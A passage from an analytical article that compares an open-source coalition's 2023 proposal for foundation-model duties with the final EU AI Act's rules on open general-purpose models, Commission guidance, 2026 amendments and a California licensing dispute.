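The coalition provided that detail in July, in the fifth recommendation of its paper. EleutherAI and its partners proposed that four parts of Article 28b should apply to all foundation models that a provider puts into service or makes available on the market. These parts cover risk assessment (2a), data governance (2b), technical documentation (2e) and generative AI (paragraph 4). The rest of the article would apply only to models that are commercially deployed or that pass a threshold. The AI Office, a new EU body for supervising the Act, would set the threshold based on current research and review it periodically.

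This upper tier contained three of the four duties the coalition had called impractical: quality management, energy logging and the ten-year archive. It also contained registration and point 2(c), the draft's main requirement for safety and security testing. The coalition had not objected to 2(c) and did not explain why small developers should be exempt from it. But point 2(a) stayed in the baseline, even though the coalition had objected to its mention of independent experts. The paper offered no new wording for 2(a), so a legislator who copied the proposal literally would have kept that mention.

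The other four recommendations were less detailed. The coalition asked for a definition of "AI component" and a clear statement that developing open components together and posting them in public repositories does not trigger duties under the Act. It supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office and wanted the office to work with open-source developers. It also wanted the research exemption to allow limited testing in real-world conditions, so that researchers could offer public demos.

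### Three releases under the proposal

The two tiers pose a problem because the phrase "made available on the market" appears in the trigger for both. In its July announcement, Open Future explained that the phrase means supply in the course of a commercial activity, and that marketed models would therefore be subject to the full set of duties. Only models that are put into service without being marketed, and that fall below the threshold, would be subject to the baseline duties alone.

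Under the coalition's second recommendation, posting a model's weights in a public repository counts as neither marketing nor putting into service. A non-profit that only posts its weights would therefore have no duties, not even the baseline ones. If a court disagreed and treated the upload as marketing, the non-profit would have to meet all the duties, including having a quality management system. Either way, it would not be left with the baseline duties alone, the middle position that the coalition seems to have designed for it.

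If the non-profit also runs the model on a free public website, it has probably put the model into service. Below the threshold, it would owe only the baseline duties. The tiers work best in this case, although the coalition's research exemption might have excused a small demo from those duties too.

A paid service would have to meet every duty, whatever its size. A two-person startup charging for a small model would need a quality management system, even though Open Future had complained in May that Article 28b would shut out smaller players "both open and closed source".

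The detailed wording also applied the threshold only to models put into service, so an organisation could have published the weights of a very powerful model non-commercially and stayed outside both tiers. This was probably a drafting error, because the coalition's summary placed any model above the threshold in the upper tier.

### What the final Act requires

The negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. It speaks of general-purpose AI models where Parliament had written "foundation models", and it replaced Article 28b with a shorter list of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text, a provider must:

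- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this label if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk.

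*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack.

The table compares the draft, the coalition's proposal and the Act. An "ordinary" open model here is one that meets the conditions of Article 53(2) and has no systemic risk.

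| Duty in Article 28b | Tier the coalition proposed | Ordinary open model under the Act | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Identify and reduce risks | All models | No duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| 2(b) Data governance | All models | No general duty | No general duty, but the documentation must cover the data |
| 2(c) Performance, safety, security and testing | Upper tier | No duty | Model evaluation, adversarial testing and cybersecurity |
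| 2(d) Energy saving and logging | Upper tier | No duty | The documentation must cover energy consumption |
| 2(e) Technical documentation | All models | Excused, if the provider publishes information on architecture and use | Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model |
| 2(f) Quality management system | Upper tier | No duty | No duty under that name |
| 2(g) Registration | Upper tier | No duty | Notification to the Commission |
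| 3 Ten-year archive | Upper tier | No duty | Documentation kept up to date throughout the model's life |
| 4 Rules for generative AI | All models | Training summary and copyright policy | Training summary and copyright policy |

The Act exempted open models from documentation requirements that the coalition had accepted. It also dropped the general risk assessment and data governance requirements for ordinary models, open or closed, although the coalition had been willing to keep them.

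The relief is limited, because a developer still has to publish some documentation to qualify. The Act also goes further than Parliament's draft on training data. It requires a public summary of all training content, as Open Future had wanted, rather than only copyrighted works, and it adds an explicit duty to have a copyright policy.

### Did the coalition influence the result?

Like the coalition's proposal, the final law places light duties on most models and heavier ones on models above a threshold. The coalition would have moved a model into the upper tier when it was deployed commercially, whereas Article 51 uses capability and computing power. The legislators also wrote the first threshold into the law instead of leaving it to the AI Office.

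The evidence that GitHub influenced Article 53(2), the Act's open-source exemption, is only circumstantial, whereas TNW named GitHub as responsible for an amendment after the copyright campaign. The Act's reasons for the exemption resemble the coalition's. According to recitals quoted in the European Commission's guidance (2025), open models contribute to research and innovation, and publishing the weights and related information provides transparency. However, Parliament had already adopted an exemption for open components before the July paper, and other groups had also lobbied for one. It is also hard to credit the coalition with the relief from documentation duties, because it had not asked for that.

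### Which models and uploads the Act covers

The European Commission answered most of the practical questions a year later, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That probably leaves out Pythia, the research suite at the centre of the coalition's registration complaint. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, so:

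6 × 12 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

This is about a fifth of the Commission's figure, though the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission also treats different stages of a model's development as one model, so Pythia's 2,464 checkpoints would not now each count as a separate model.

Fine-tuners also benefit. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the original model's training compute, and even then they have to document only their own changes.

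The Commission's guidelines list a model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, which is nearly the opposite of what the coalition requested. But the Act's definition still requires a commercial activity, and the Commission wants its examples read case by case, in line with that definition. Non-profits are therefore about as unsure as they were in 2023 whether uploading a model counts as placing it on the market. A legal study, *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, lists non-commercial models among the possible loopholes in the Act.

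The consequences are milder. If the law applies to the upload, the uploader of an ordinary open model, rather than the hosting site, must provide a copyright policy and a training summary. For collaborations, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the collaboration itself. An informal group of volunteers may still be unsure which of them is the provider.

### What counts as open source

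For a model to qualify for the exemption, its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rejects licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. It accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. BLOOM's "Responsible AI License" would have to meet those conditions.

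Under the rule on research licences, a university that forbids commercial use of its model loses the exemption and may owe more documentation than one that lets companies use the model freely. The university could still argue that its release was not a commercial activity, but that argument is less certain than the exemption.

The Commission is less strict about charging than Parliament's draft, which treated paid technical support as a sign of commercial activity. Providers may charge for optional support and premium extras as long as the model itself stays free. They lose the exemption if users must buy support to get access, or can reach the model only through a website that charges them or shows them paid advertisements. The coalition's paid service could therefore keep the exemption if its provider also published the weights under an open licence.

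A free chatbot demo is an AI system as well as a way to use a model. The Act has a separate open-source exemption for systems, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited". The exemption does not cover systems that interact directly with people, as most demos do.

### Researchers who publish

The coalition's fourth recommendation, on research, fared less well than its fifth. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publishing can take researchers outside the Act's research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. But it mentions only putting into service, and they conclude that it does not cover placing a model on the market. The exemption for product research, Article 2(8), ends when the product reaches the market. Meanwhile,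 major conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models.

They have found a real gap between the law and scientific practice, but they go too far when they warn that researchers would face the same requirements as Meta or Google. A researcher who publishes an ordinary model under a qualifying licence has to provide only a copyright policy and a training summary, and many research models are too small to count as general-purpose. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for developers, describes "full or partial exemptions" for research and open-source models. The warning matters most for researchers who build systems for high-risk uses such as hiring or education, because an open licence does not exempt those systems.

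### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July that year and a template for the training summary two weeks later, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Providers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while those who don't must explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information. For an ordinary open model, the code is relevant mostly for its guidance on copyright.

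Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

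The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this structure. The official text of Articles 51 and 53 shows no amendments, and the open-source exemption and the 10^25 threshold still stand. The Omnibus did rewrite the procedure for assessing codes of practice, and the new paragraph no longer lets the Commission make a code generally valid across the EU.

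Another amended provision, Article 25(4), matters more to open developers. It requires a company that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers on the information and help they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the provision may therefore require the developer of an open language model to sign an agreement with a company that built a hiring tool on it, even though Article 53(2) excuses the same developer from documenting the model for such companies. The coalition had wanted open-source developers to be free of this obligation, and it is hard to see how a volunteer group would negotiate with everyone who downloads its files.

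### Research artefacts in 2026

In 2023 the coalition described open models as mainly research artifacts, and that description still fits some of them. In his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert distinguishes projects like Pythia, which publish training data and code for others to study, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which release mainly the weights.

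The description no longer fits the leading open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it also reports that none of 16 notable open releases included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

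Companies also use these models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

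This makes the Act's threshold look wiser than a test based mainly on commercial deployment. A model three months behind the frontier can do much the same good or harm whether or not its developer charges for it. But such models also pose a problem for the Act, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones because it is 93 days behind. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and does not accept safety measures as a reason to avoid the classification.

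### The dispute over California's AI Transparency Act

In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in a letter asking California to change SB 1000, a proposed amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act. The amendment would require a developer to terminate a user's licence within 72 hours of learning that the user had modified the system so that it no longer complied with the law. GitHub objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and recommended an EU code under which developers only have to inform downstream users of good documentation practices. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, called this misdirection in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He replied that permissive licences let distributors add their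 own terms, and that copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms, already end when someone breaks them. He also fairly pointed out that GitHub had not named any model that the law would stop anyone from releasing. But Kühn treats widely used generative AI as running on a company's server, which overlooks the models that people download and run themselves. A developer who adds a termination clause to a permissive licence also gives those people less security than the original licence did.
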